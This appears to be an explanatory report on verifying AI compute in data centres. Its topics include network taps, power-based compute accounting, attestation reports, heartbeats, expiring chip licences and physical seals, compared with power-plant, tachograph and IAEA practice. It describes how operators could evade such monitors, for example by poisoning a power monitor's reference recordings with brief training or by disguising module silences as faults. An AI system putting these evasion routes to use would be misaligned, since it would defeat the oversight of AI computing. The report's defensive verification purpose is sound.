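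Tapping the links inside a cluster is a compromise between securing the building and securing each chip. Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to tap an accelerator's connections to its memory or its neighbours, because the memory is in the same package and NVLink, which connects neighbouring accelerators, is proprietary. Links between servers or racks are slower, at around 100 gigabytes per second, and have more open specifications. Even so, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it would have to keep random samples or process the data immediately. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code.

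The number of places to check varies enormously. For the example data centre, rough numbers would be:

| Module | Positions to check | What the verifier has to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway at the edge | About 25, if each serves 4,000 accelerators | Any other way for data to leave the building |
| Tap on each server's network links | About 100,000, with one link per accelerator | Extra network cards, and joint work inside a server |
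| Power meter on each server | 25,000, with two feeds per server | Another feed or a battery |
| Interlock on the accelerator chip | One design, repeated 100,000 times | A flaw in the design, or altered chips |

An interlock on the chip has the fewest places to check on site. The factory fixes its position, so the verifier can examine the design once and then check only that the chips are genuine and unaltered. But it requires new chips and the manufacturer's help. Among modules that could be added to existing systems, the edge gateway has by far the fewest devices, but an inspector also has to search the rest of the building for other network exits.

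### Using electricity to look for a bypass

Hidden work uses electricity and chip time whichever way its data travels. This is why Baker and colleagues propose checking declared work against a site's electricity use, a method they call compute accounting. In one version, a meter on the power distribution unit connected to each server shows how many hours the accelerators were active. The verifier then calculates how many of those hours the declared work accounts for:

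hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on real work. Suppose each accelerator in the example data centre can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. If all 100,000 are active for a day, the verifier has to account for 2.4 million chip-hours. The operator declares work that required 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the best achievable utilisation is 40%, that work accounts for 2.22 million chip-hours, and the remainder is equivalent to 7,400 accelerators doing something else all day. At 45%, the remainder is equivalent to 17,700 accelerators.

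A disagreement of five percentage points about efficiency changes the estimate of possible hidden computing by more than 10,000 accelerators. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. Data from similar workloads would narrow the range, but an honest operator with inefficient software could still appear to be hiding something.

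Another version estimates operations directly from power. The verifier multiplies the energy used by the number of operations the chip performs per unit of energy. Operations per unit of energy also vary with clock speed, temperature, the type of arithmetic and how often the chip fetches data from memory.

The verifier can also compare the pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces from a single H200 and distinguished training from answering queries and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. A meter further from the chip is easier to install but gives less detail. In simulations for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a data-centre power meter could detect training in which the chips work in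 step. Detection relies on a regular cycle in power use, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it.

Power accounting works best as a check on the taps. If the gateway's records account for only half the activity suggested by the electricity use, the verifier has reason to go back and look for another cable.

### Testing an installation

In a commissioning test, the verifier runs known activity on a newly installed system and compares the module's report with it. For the example data centre, with a gateway at the edge and a meter on each power feed, the procedure might look like this:

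1. *Compare the cabling with the approved drawing.* Inspectors tick off every cable, module and power feed. This catches missing modules, taps in the wrong port and visible cables that aren't on the drawing. It doesn't catch an error in the drawing itself or a cable behind a wall.
2. *Trace every link from end to end.* Inspectors start where cables enter the building and follow each one inwards, including fibres that seem to be unused. They can send a pulse of light down a fibre and time the reflections to find its length and most of its joints. If the drawing gives 80 metres and the pulse indicates 130, the fibre goes somewhere it shouldn't. They can also disconnect all the approved links and try to reach the cluster from outside. This step catches mislabelled cables, hidden branches and forgotten maintenance lines, but it can miss a radio link that is switched off.
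3. *Run a known workload.* The verifier supplies the program and the data. To test the gateway, it can send out a large file of random numbers, which the network can't compress. To test the power meters, it can leave some servers idle and load others. This catches dead sensors and swapped connections. If the verifier loads server 4,017 and the meter for server 4,018 responds, someone has mixed them up.
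4. *Compare the module's report with the expected traffic and power.* Suppose the verifier sends 10 terabytes over four equally shared links and the gateway's hashes cover only 7.5. One link probably has no working tap. If a server should draw 8 kilowatts and its metered total is 4, there is probably an unmetered feed. The server meters should also add up to the building's total, after allowing for cooling and losses. A surplus of 3.2 megawatts would be about right for 400 servers without meters.
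5. *Repeat the checks at random times.* This catches a bypass that the operator removed for the first inspection or added after it. A fixed date would give the operator time to tidy up.

A successful workload test can't replace tracing the cables. If a hidden fibre is idle during the test, all the test data goes through the gateway and the figures match. Power readings from normal operation help because the operator eventually has to use the hidden fibre.

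The verifier may also want to keep recordings of the known workload as a reference for later monitoring, though Kimpson's experiment shows how that can go wrong. Kimpson recorded the H200 generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle, then fitted a model to raise an alarm at any unfamiliar pattern. On the test day, the model caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared queries, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

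Kimpson then spoiled the reference in several ways. When the recordings left out idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, a fault nobody would overlook. Including training in the recordings was more dangerous. The alarm threshold depended on 340 five-second windows, and adding 18 windows of training raised it enough for the monitor to miss one kind of hidden training entirely, but caused no extra alarms on declared work. An operator could therefore disable this part of the monitoring by slipping a minute and a half of training into a recording of about half an hour.

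A monitor that raises no alarm may therefore be broken. The verifier can check by openly running some training and seeing if the alarm goes off. This training has to resemble what the operator might try to hide, because with the 18 extra windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed training that shared the chip with declared queries. Kimpson also recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and spread them over several sessions, because a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. These results come from one GPU running a small model, so the percentages may not hold for a large site, where operators would have many more kinds of work to declare.

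### How American power plants certify their monitors

Regulators have long dealt with a similar problem in power-plant chimneys. Under the American acid-rain programme, which Congress created in 1990, a plant needs an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits, so a monitor that reads too low saves the plant money. Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the owner to put each monitor where its measurements represent the plant's total emissions. The owner has to demonstrate this with tests in the chimney where the monitor will work.

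For a typical sulphur dioxide monitor, the main tests are:

- *Calibration error.* Once a day for seven operating days, technicians feed the monitor two gases of known concentration, one near zero and one near the top of its range. Each reading must be within 2.5% of the monitor's full range.
- *Linearity.* Technicians use low, medium and high concentrations, three times each. The average reading at each level must be within 5% of the true value.
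- *Relative accuracy.* Testers put separate reference equipment in the same chimney while the plant is running and compare the two sets of measurements over at least nine runs. The error must not exceed 10%.

Only the relative-accuracy test is much use for checking placement. A monitor can measure bottled gas perfectly even if its probe is in a part of the chimney where the concentration is unusually low. The test would reveal this problem because the reference equipment samples across the chimney.

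Relative accuracy is (|*d*| + |*c*|) ÷ *R*, where *R* is the average reference measurement, *d* is the average difference between the reference and the monitor, and *c* is an allowance for statistical uncertainty. If the reference averages 200 parts per million, the monitor averages 192 and the allowance is 3, the relative accuracy is (8 + 3) ÷ 200, or 5.5%, which passes. But the monitor reads low by more than the allowance, so the owner has to multiply its later readings by 1 + 8 ÷ 192, or about 1.04, which removes any gain from a monitor that passes but consistently reads a little low.

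After certification, technicians repeat the calibration check daily and the linearity test in each quarter in which the plant runs for long enough. They normally repeat the relative-accuracy test every two such quarters, or every four if the last error was 7.5% or less. If the owner moves the probe, the owner must recertify the monitor. Part 75 also covers bypass chimneys, which let gas avoid the main monitor. The owner generally has to monitor the bypass too, or report a high assumed value when gas goes through it.

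When a monitor fails to produce valid data, the owner has to fill the gap with a number that becomes less favourable as the monitor becomes less reliable:

| Share of operating hours with valid data, over roughly the past year | Value for a missing hour |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | The average of the hours before and after the gap; if the gap exceeds 24 hours, at least the 90th percentile of recent readings |
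| 90% to 95% | The same average; if the gap exceeds 8 hours, at least the 95th percentile |
| 80% to 90% | The highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could potentially produce |

"Recent" means the last 720 hours of valid data. A short fault in a reliable monitor costs the owner almost nothing, but an owner that keeps switching the monitor off soon has to pay as if its emissions were at the highest possible concentration.

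Much of this would suit AI hardware. A regulator could require a test in the actual building, an independent measurement alongside the module's own, scheduled repeats, and a new certificate whenever someone moves a module or changes the network. The known workload would serve the same purpose as the bottled gas. However, an operator's software might detect a test and behave differently, which isn't a risk with a chimney, and a second fibre is much harder to find than a second chimney.

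The pass marks would have to be stricter than those for pollution monitors. A monitor that misses 5% of a plant's sulphur dioxide understates the total by about 5%, which a regulator can tolerate or correct. If taps miss 5% of a data centre's cables, the operator can send all of its hidden results through those cables. A 10% tolerance on the example site's electricity would leave 10 megawatts unexplained, enough for about 10,000 accelerators.

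The missing-data rule is the most useful part to copy, at least if the law limits the total computing used for a training run. For each hour without valid data, the regulator could assume that all 100,000 accelerators had worked on that run at full speed. At the peak rate assumed earlier, this would add 3.6 × 10²³ operations per hour, so 278 missing hours would use up a limit of 10²⁶ operations. The operator couldn't gain by creating a gap, because it couldn't have done more computing in that time than the regulator assumed. If the law bans a type of training outright, though, an equally strict rule would have to assume that the operator broke the ban, and few operators would accept that because a sensor failed.

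## Confirming that the module is on and stays on

An operator can switch off a genuine module in the right place, and a module can also be on without doing its job. "Activated" can mean any of four things:

- *Powered.* The module has electricity and responds to messages.
- *Running approved firmware.* The code it loaded is the version that the verifier examined, without alterations.
- *Set to the required mode.* Its monitoring functions are on, and any maintenance or debugging settings are off.
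- *Acting on what it observes.* It measures real activity and then does what the rule requires, such as recording a transfer or blocking it.

A smoke alarm can be the right model, with a fresh battery and its switch in the right position, and still stay silent in a fire because its sensor has failed. An inspector can check the model, battery and switch by looking at the alarm, but needs to expose it to smoke to test the sensor.

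### What an attestation report shows

The confidential-computing mode of Nvidia's accelerators is a good test case because an owner can turn it on or off and an outsider can check remotely whether it is on. The mode protects a cloud customer's data from the cloud company. It encrypts data on its way to the GPU and stops the host computer, which controls the GPU, from reading the GPU's memory. Nvidia's release notes cover the mode on its Hopper chips, such as the H100, and on the newer Blackwell B200. Before sending any data, the customer can request an attestation report through the same kind of challenge and signature that a verifier would use to identify a module.

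Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything in the result of this check. The current version has 31 entries for each GPU, many about whether certificates are valid. The entries most useful to a regulator give the chip's model and unique identity, the versions of its driver and firmware, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. Others record whether the reply contains the right challenge and whether the chip's measurements, which are hashes of its code and settings, match Nvidia's reference values.

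| State | Evidence in the report | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Powered | A signed reply to a fresh challenge | Good, for whichever device holds the key |
| Running approved firmware | Version numbers, matching measurements, secure boot | Good, if the approved firmware is itself sound |
| Set to the required mode | Debugging status and some indirect signs | Partial |
| Acting on what it observes | None | None |

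No entry in the report directly states that confidential computing mode is on, so the verifier has to infer it. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users who can't retrieve a report to make sure the mode is on, so a chip with the mode off will probably return no report. The mode also has a developer version for investigating performance problems. According to an article in the computing magazine ACM Queue, the report shows when this version is on. A compliance module's report should have an explicit entry for every setting that matters, including maintenance mode.

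Nothing in the list describes what the GPU is computing or whether it has enforced a rule. Nvidia's customers don't need this, because they already know what work they sent. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that current attestation tools can verify where a workload came from and that it is isolated, but not how it uses the chip. The H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and an operator with full control of the host can reset or forge its counters. Confidential mode gives a regulator a trustworthy signature, but on today's chips it also disables all of the GPU's performance counters, which the regulator would most like to have signed. The ACM Queue article explains that the hardware does this because the counters could leak a customer's secrets.

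To find out whether a module is acting on what it observes, the verifier has to give it something to observe, such as the known workload from the commissioning test, repeated at random times. Monfared and colleagues tested another approach, which works even if neither the GPU nor its host is trustworthy. They gave a GPU calculations to perform and timed its answers, since a GPU that is busy with other work takes longer. A verifier could use this method to check an operator's claim that an accelerator is idle. The paper presents the timings as clues rather than proof, and the calculations take up power and chip time.

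Operators also have a commercial reason to turn a security mode off. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that confidential mode reduced the text output of language models running on H100s by 4% to 8%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. If the loss were the same across the example data centre, the operator would lose the output of 4,000 to 8,000 accelerators, which are worth roughly $100 million to $200 million.

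Even an accurate report is true only for the moment when the chip signed it. The challenge proves that the chip signed the report after the verifier asked, but a server that passes can restart in a different mode minutes later. It helps to ask more often, and to have the module count its restarts and mode changes on a counter that can only go up and include the count in every report. If the counter is secure and two reports give the same count, the module stayed on in the same mode between them.

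### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a signed message that a module sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. The simplest version would contain only the module's identity, but then the operator could record one message and replay it every day. A better message, number *n* in the series, would be:

*mₙ* = (identity, *n*, restart count, mode, latest challenge, hash of *mₙ₋₁*)

The module sends *mₙ* with the signature Sign(*s*, *mₙ*), where *s* is its private key. The number *n* goes up by one with each message, so the verifier can see if one is missing. The hash ties each message to the previous one, so nobody can later replace a message in the middle of the series. The challenge prevents the operator from collecting next month's heartbeats in advance. The verifier could broadcast one challenge to every module instead of contacting each one separately.

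Frequent heartbeat messages add little network traffic. If all 12,500 modules in the example data centre sent a message every minute, the verifier would receive 18 million a day. For 2.5 million servers it would be 3.6 billion, but at a kilobyte each this is only about 42 megabytes per second. False alarms are a bigger problem. If one message in a thousand goes missing, the example site alone would lose 18,000 a day. A sensible system would send messages often and raise an alarm only when several in a row fail to arrive.

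With daily heartbeats, a single missing message leaves up to two days between the messages on either side of it. What the verifier should make of the gap depends on what comes afterwards:

| What the verifier sees | Likely innocent cause | What would suggest interference |
|---|---|---|
| The missing messages arrive late, with an unbroken series of numbers | A network fault | The server's power use doesn't match the late reports |
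| The numbering resumes and the restart count is one higher | A power cut or a repair | The power meter shows the server working during the gap |
| Every server in a rack falls silent together | A failed network switch or power feed | The same rack falls silent every week |
| A new module replaces the silent one | The old module broke | Nobody can produce the old module |
| Messages continue but the mode has changed | Maintenance | The change lasts much longer than the job |

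Messages that arrive late are weaker evidence than ones that arrive on time. A network failure that delays messages also keeps new challenges from reaching the module, so the late messages prove only that the module signed them sometime between the last challenge it received and their delivery.

Sometimes the checking system itself causes a missing report. Intel, which runs an attestation service for devices including Nvidia's GPUs, warns that a challenge can expire before a slow service completes the check, and recommends that software retry automatically. Nvidia's troubleshooting guide lists driver bugs and corrupted data among the reasons a chip may fail to produce a valid report. A verifier that treated every failure as an offence would often be investigating software bugs.

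### Which silences to investigate

Suppose 99.9% of daily heartbeats arrive from the 12,500 servers in the example data centre. On an average day, 12 or 13 will be missing. If the faults are independent, the number missing will be between 6 and 19 on about 95% of days, so 50 missing heartbeats would stand out but 17 would not.

An operator could therefore switch off five extra modules a day without making any single day look unusual. Over 30 days, however, the verifier would count about 525 silences instead of the expected 375, and chance would rarely move the total by more than 40. This test works only if the verifier knows the honest rate of silences. An operator whose network was suspiciously unreliable from the start would raise its own baseline, much as hidden training can spoil the reference recordings for a power monitor.

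Among 2.5 million servers with 20 million accelerators between them, the same rate would mean 2,500 silent servers each day, and the verifier would have more than 900,000 silences a year to explain. The servers silent on a given day would hold 20,000 accelerators, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in 58 days at the peak speed assumed earlier. If the faults were random, nobody could use them that way in practice, because the servers would be scattered around the world and different servers would be silent each day. The danger is that one operator could account for a large share of the silences, and this would not be visible in the worldwide total. The verifier should therefore compare each operator with its own expected rate as well as watching the total.

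Most of the sorting can be automated. To take invented but plausible figures, if a second attempt within the hour resolved 80% of the 2,500 silences, 500 would remain. If repair records and power readings explained 90% of those, inspectors would have 50 servers a day to check. I would have inspectors start with servers that draw full power while silent. A broken server normally draws little or no power, but a server using 8 kilowatts without a working module is doing unsupervised work, whatever the reason for the silence.

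Inspectors should next investigate servers that go silent repeatedly. If faults were independent, the chance of a server missing two particular days in a row would be one in a million, which would produce two or three cases a day among 2.5 million servers. The real number would be much higher, because a broken module stays broken until somebody repairs it. But those modules need attention anyway, so investigating them isn't wasted effort. Inspectors should also visit a few servers whose silences look ordinary, since a competent violator would try to make its silences look ordinary too.

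### What happens to the server when the module stops

A design that relies only on heartbeats is fail-open, meaning the server keeps running whatever happens to its module. In a fail-closed design, the server stops or slows down when its module is missing, off or unlicensed.

Sometimes a module's placement determines whether it fails closed or open. A gateway that carries all of a cluster's traffic is fail-closed, because the traffic stops if the gateway does. A power meter or a passive splitter on a fibre is fail-open, so any consequence of its failure has to come from the regulator, which may not notice or may not act. The Trusted Computing Group warns that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only stores the results and nobody looks at them. The verifier has to be able to grant or withhold something depending on the result.

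With a fail-closed design, the verifier no longer has to find out why 12 or 13 servers are silent, because the operator can't use them until it fixes their modules. The design also works between checks.

Stopping a server at its first missed heartbeat would be too disruptive, though. In the example data centre, 12 or 13 servers would stop each day, mostly because of harmless faults. The chance of a day without a false stop would be 0.999 to the power of 12,500, or about four in a million. In a large training run, the accelerators work in step, so one stopped server can hold up all the others. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the largest AI clusters have almost no slack and need nearly every component to work.

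A grace period removes most of these false stops. If a server stops only after its module has been silent for seven days, random network faults will almost never stop it, and a module that is still silent by then is probably broken or off. But this also lets a server run unsupervised for up to a week. Another option is to slow the server in stages. The NVIDIA *Client Licensing User Guide* describes software for sharing a GPU between users that starts at full capability and, if it can't obtain a licence, loses performance after 20 minutes and again after 24 hours. The missing-data rule for power plants works on a similar principle, but the penalty for a long gap affects the plant's accounts rather than its operation.

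### Licences that run out

The best-developed fail-closed proposals use licences that expire. A 2024 report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, called the idea offline licensing. In O'Gara and colleagues' summary, the scheme combines a signed licence file that allows a chip to do a certain amount of work, a meter that tracks how much it has done, and a throttle that slows or stops it when the allowance runs out. Ansari reports that in RAND's version a GPU without a valid licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Chip companies already sell something similar. Intel On Demand, for example, requires customers to buy a licence to use certain processor features.

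Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that could run on existing chips:

1. When the chip starts, or uses up its current licence, it looks in its memory for another one.
2. It checks that the licence names this particular chip, has a higher number than any licence it has used before, and carries the regulator's signature.
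3. If it finds no valid licence, it refuses to compute and asks for one.
4. If it finds one, it records the licence number so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. It counts down as it works. At zero, it stops and returns to the first step.

The allowance is measured in clock cycles, the basic ticks that time a chip's work, and the paper's example licence permits 10¹⁵ of them. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, this would last just under a week. A chip can store spare licences so that its work isn't interrupted, but spares also delay enforcement. An operator with four unused one-week licences could keep using the chip for more than a month after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator require an attestation that the chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

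Petrie thought the firmware could be ready in about six months and in use within a year. Two years later, Ansari still classed chip-enforced licences as needing research and development. The firmware would make unlicensed use harder, but Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat it and hopes they would be too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips.

A later design, proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), spreads the same function across the whole chip using thousands of small "security blocks", each responsible for a simple operation that the chip can't do without. Every block generates a random number and permits a limited amount of work only after it receives a licence containing that number and a valid signature. The allowance is zero whenever the power comes on, whereas Nvidia's commercial software starts at full capability. A block needs about 40,000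 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks contain only the regulator's public key, so an attacker couldn't steal a secret from them.

This security creates a lot of work for whoever issues the licences. Each block needs its own licence, so one renewal for a data centre with 100,000 chips of 10,000 blocks each would take a billion signatures. Renewing daily would require about 11,600 signatures per second. Fewer blocks or longer licences would reduce the load, but O'Gara and colleagues list licensing at the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips as an open question.

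Expiring licences also let the verifier test whether the modules enforce them. With the operator's agreement, the verifier can withhold renewal from ten randomly chosen servers and watch their power meters. If the servers keep running at full power after their licences run out, the modules aren't enforcing the licences, even if every attestation report is in order.

### A module that starts before the server

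A module can also check the host computer's firmware when a server starts. If the module powers on before the host, it can do this before any of the operator's software is running and able to interfere.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial of such a module. The company, which develops verification technology, is fitting the module to two servers with eight H100s each in a government-funded research institute. A control board starts before the host, verifies the firmware of the server's components, gives the server a secure identity and signs its power readings. Another device in the cluster compares these readings and other signals with a signed list of the jobs the operator has declared, and issues a receipt. This comparison goes further than Nvidia's attestation report because it depends on what the servers do.

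A board in this position could also refuse to let the host start until every check had passed. In Lucid's published design, the board checks and signs, so the server would be fail-open unless engineers added this power to block startup. Even then, the board would control only startup, and a server that ran for six months without restarting would be checked only once in that time. The verifier would therefore still need heartbeats or expiring licences.

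The institute's own team will test the system by attacking it, using a plan that Lucid can't review in advance, and the parties will publish the results even if the attacks succeed. The project has 18 months, and one target is to estimate computing from power with an error of no more than 10%. That would be useful for checking two servers but, like the 10% tolerance for pollution monitors, would be too loose for a site as large as the example data centre. Lucid says nobody has solved the problem of scaling up from two servers to 100,000 accelerators. It considers the hardest parts to be the number of devices that would have to sit in the path of the data and the need to confirm that they are properly installed.

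### Objections to fail-closed hardware

The most practical objection is that lawful work would stop if a licence server crashed, a cable broke or the regulator's staff went on strike. Petrie proposes licences that last for days and backup routes for delivering them, including satellite links and, as a last resort, a storage device carried to the site. Commercial systems already work without a permanent connection. Nvidia offers a licence server that runs inside the customer's own data centre with no connection to Nvidia, and a backup can take over if it fails. The customer downloads licences elsewhere and loads them by hand.

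I find this answer convincing for short interruptions, although each extra day of tolerance lets a forbidden activity continue for another day after the regulator refuses to renew. A week seems acceptable for making sure that modules stay on, but it would be too long for stopping a newly discovered dangerous training run.

A second worry is that everything depends on one component. Ansari makes this criticism of the guarantee processor, which is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks but would disable the whole scheme if it failed. Petrie's distributed blocks reduce this risk inside the chip, but every block could share the same design flaw, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs that rely on different assumptions.

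The regulator's private key is another weak point. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were lost, every chip would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

The political objection, which is harder to answer, is that whoever renews the licences can switch off another country's chips by doing nothing. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote disablement, because many states would refuse to give a rival that much leverage. The usual reply is to share the power, for example by requiring signatures from two-thirds of an agreed group of regulators. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

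Sharing the power also creates a trade-off, because requiring fewer signatures protects a country from being switched off unfairly but makes it easier for that country to ignore the agreement. If nine regulators take part and six must sign, any four can stop the chips by withholding their signatures. If only two must sign, a country and one loyal ally can keep its chips running even if the other seven object. Nor can the parties let chips run until somebody objects, because, as Petrie points out, an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is shielded and offline.

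States might find a narrower design easier to accept. The accelerator could require a signed message from the module in its own server, and stop running if the module disappeared, without needing permission from abroad. This design would give up the power to halt a country's computing in an emergency, but it would still make it difficult to run the server with its module off, which is all the verifier needs for this part of the check.

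### Tachographs in European lorries

European regulators have years of experience checking that a device stays on when its owner has a reason to want it off. EU law limits how long lorry drivers can work without a rest and requires most heavy lorries to carry a tachograph, which records driving time, speed and distance. A driver or haulier may earn more if the record is wrong.

The tachograph has seals, and an approved workshop must inspect it at least every two years. Since June 2019, new lorries have had a "smart" version that roadside officers can read by short-range radio as the lorry drives past. The radio message includes warning signs but not the full driving record. It reports details such as the latest attempted security breach, the longest power interruption, sensor faults, the dates of the last two calibrations, and any conflict between the tachograph's movement record and other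 evidence that the lorry was moving. A power interruption is much like a gap in a module's heartbeats, and a movement conflict may show that the device isn't recording the lorry's actual movement.

Under the EU's tachograph regulation, the message can't lead to an automatic fine. Officers instead use it to decide which lorries to stop, which is sensible because the signal has many innocent explanations. They normally have to delete the data within three hours unless it suggests manipulation.

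Choosing which lorries to stop by their warning signs makes detection results hard to interpret. Suppose 10,000 lorries pass a reader and 2% have manipulated tachographs. If the warning signs pick out half of these 200 lorries and 1% of the rest, officers will stop 198 lorries and find manipulation in 100. The detection rate will be 51%, although only 2% of all the lorries have manipulated tachographs, and officers will miss the other 100. If they stopped 198 lorries at random, they would catch only about four, but they would have a fair estimate of how common manipulation was. A regulator of AI hardware would need some random checks for the same reason.

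### Diesel emission controls

American diesel pickups show how poor compliance can be when a vehicle still runs without the required equipment and few people check. In November 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that owners had removed or disabled the emission controls on more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade, or roughly 15% of those certified with them. The agency expected these trucks to emit more than 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes. It based the estimate on its investigations of companies that supplied the parts and software for disabling the controls, which is similar to using delivery records to find missing chips. If 15% of the modules in the example data centre were off, 15,000 accelerators would be running unsupervised.

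Diesel vehicles also show that fail-closed designs can create pressure to relax them. Many heavy trucks need a special fluid to reduce their nitrogen oxide emissions, and their software slows them down, sometimes to 5 miles per hour, if the fluid runs out or the system detects a fault. After truckers and farmers complained about sudden losses of power, the EPA issued guidance in August 2025 encouraging manufacturers to delay and soften the slowdown. Regulators of AI hardware should expect similar pressure if false alarms stop expensive machines.

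Enforcement has weakened too. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems, although civil penalties remain possible. Truck owners now face less legal risk if they disable the equipment, even though the equipment itself hasn't changed.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had emission controls installed and passed the official tests, but the controls didn't work properly on the road. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars on public roads with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. Californian and federal regulators followed up, and in September 2015 the EPA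 accused Volkswagen of using software that detected the official test and ran the controls fully only during it. The company later said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

An independent measurement during normal use exposed this. Attestation wouldn't have, because the cars were running Volkswagen's own unaltered software, and a signed report of the version would have been accurate. To measure AI hardware independently, inspectors could attach their own power meters or network taps during ordinary work, at times that neither the operator nor the module's manufacturer could predict, and compare the readings with the module's.

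## Seals, enclosures and repairs between inspections

An inspection shows only that a server was in order on the day of the visit. If inspectors come in March and again in September, they need evidence that nothing changed in between. Heartbeats and restart counts provide some, but they cover only the module's own electronics. A technician could run a cable around a network tap or add an unmetered power feed without interrupting the heartbeats, then undo the work before September. The verifier also needs physical evidence that nobody has opened the server or changed what is connected to it.

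Petrie and Aarne point out that tamper-evident seals and tamper-responsive enclosures would deter different violators. A seal only shows interference, so it would deter an operator that wants to look compliant. If an operator has decided to break the agreement openly, only an enclosure that reacts to tampering by disabling the accelerators would hinder it.

Seals also work only if inspectors check them before the cheating has achieved its purpose. At the peak speed assumed earlier, all 100,000 accelerators in the example data centre could perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days, while 3,200 of them, in 400 servers, would need almost a year. Inspectors who checked the seals every six months would catch the smaller group about halfway through, but the whole site could finish 15 runs of that size between visits.

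### How nuclear inspectors use seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sealed containers of nuclear material for decades, and much of its procedure would carry over to servers. An inspector passes a wire or fibre-optic cable through the lid and body of the container and locks the two ends inside the seal, so that nobody can lift the lid without cutting or releasing the cable. The inspector records the seal's number, the container and the date. At a later visit, an inspector checks that the cable is intact, that it still holds the container shut, and that the seal is the original one.

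Confirming that the seal is the original is the hardest part, because a violator could cut it off and fit a copy with the same number. The agency's main types of seal each have a feature that is difficult to copy:

| Seal | What is hard to copy | How an inspector checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap, about the size of a coin | Random marks inside the cap, which the agency photographs before use | Removes it, fits a new one and sends the old one to headquarters for comparison |
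| Fibre-optic | The pattern of light from a bundle of fibres that the seal cuts at random when it closes | Photographs the pattern on site and compares it with the picture from installation |
| Electronic | Secret keys inside the seal | Reads a signed log of every opening and closing, on site or remotely |

Metal caps are cheap, but inspectors get the result only after the cap reaches the laboratory. Electronic seals cost more and need batteries, but they log the time of each opening, which would be useful for servers that technicians sometimes legitimately need to open.

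According to an IAEA publication, the agency regularly sends out about 275 inspectors, and inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, or roughly 100 per inspector. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. That is an average of between two and three activities per location, so seals and cameras have to cover most of the year. Sealing every server in the example data centre would take 12,500 seals, or 45% of the number the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021.

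### Cameras and remote monitoring

A broken seal shows that somebody opened a container but not what happened next, so the IAEA also installs cameras. They take pictures at fixed intervals, which are too short for an operator to move a heavy fuel container between pictures. Each camera has a battery in case the power fails, signs its pictures so that nobody can replace them unnoticed, and sits in a sealed housing. Cameras in a data centre would have to record more often, because a technician can move a cable in seconds. They could record continuously or start recording whenever a cabinet door opens.

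For some stores, the IAEA combines two systems that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a seal and a camera. Two seals of the same model would add much less security, because anyone who learned to defeat one could defeat both. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists a dual system at a dry storage facility in Brazil among the arrangements the agency approved in the year to June 2025. In the same year, the agency approved routine remote transmission of data from reactors in the United Arab Emirates. A remote link lets inspectors find out promptly that a camera has failed, instead of discovering months of missing pictures at the next visit.

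When a seal on nuclear material fails, inspectors can count or measure the material again, and if it is all there, the breach has done little damage. An inspector who finds a broken seal on a server can confirm that the module works now, but can't examine the computing that the server has done since the last inspection. The inspector would have to reconstruct that from power and traffic records, if those are still trustworthy.

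Seals and most cameras also depend on someone coming back to check them. In February 2026 the IAEA stopped all its field verification in Iran, according to the Director General's June statement to its board (IAEA, 2026). According to a board document (IAEA, 2026), the agency had gone nearly a year without access to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium, and a check was long overdue. Any seals on that material may still be intact, but inspectors can't confirm this without access.

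### How reliable seals are

The Vulnerability Assessment Team at Argonne National Laboratory, an American government research centre, spent years examining the seals that companies and governments use. It concluded that a practised person could defeat nearly all of them quickly with simple tools, and that expensive, high-tech seals weren't reliably better than cheap ones. The team also found that inspectors who knew the signs of tampering and took the time to look for them caught far more of it than those who only read the seal's number.

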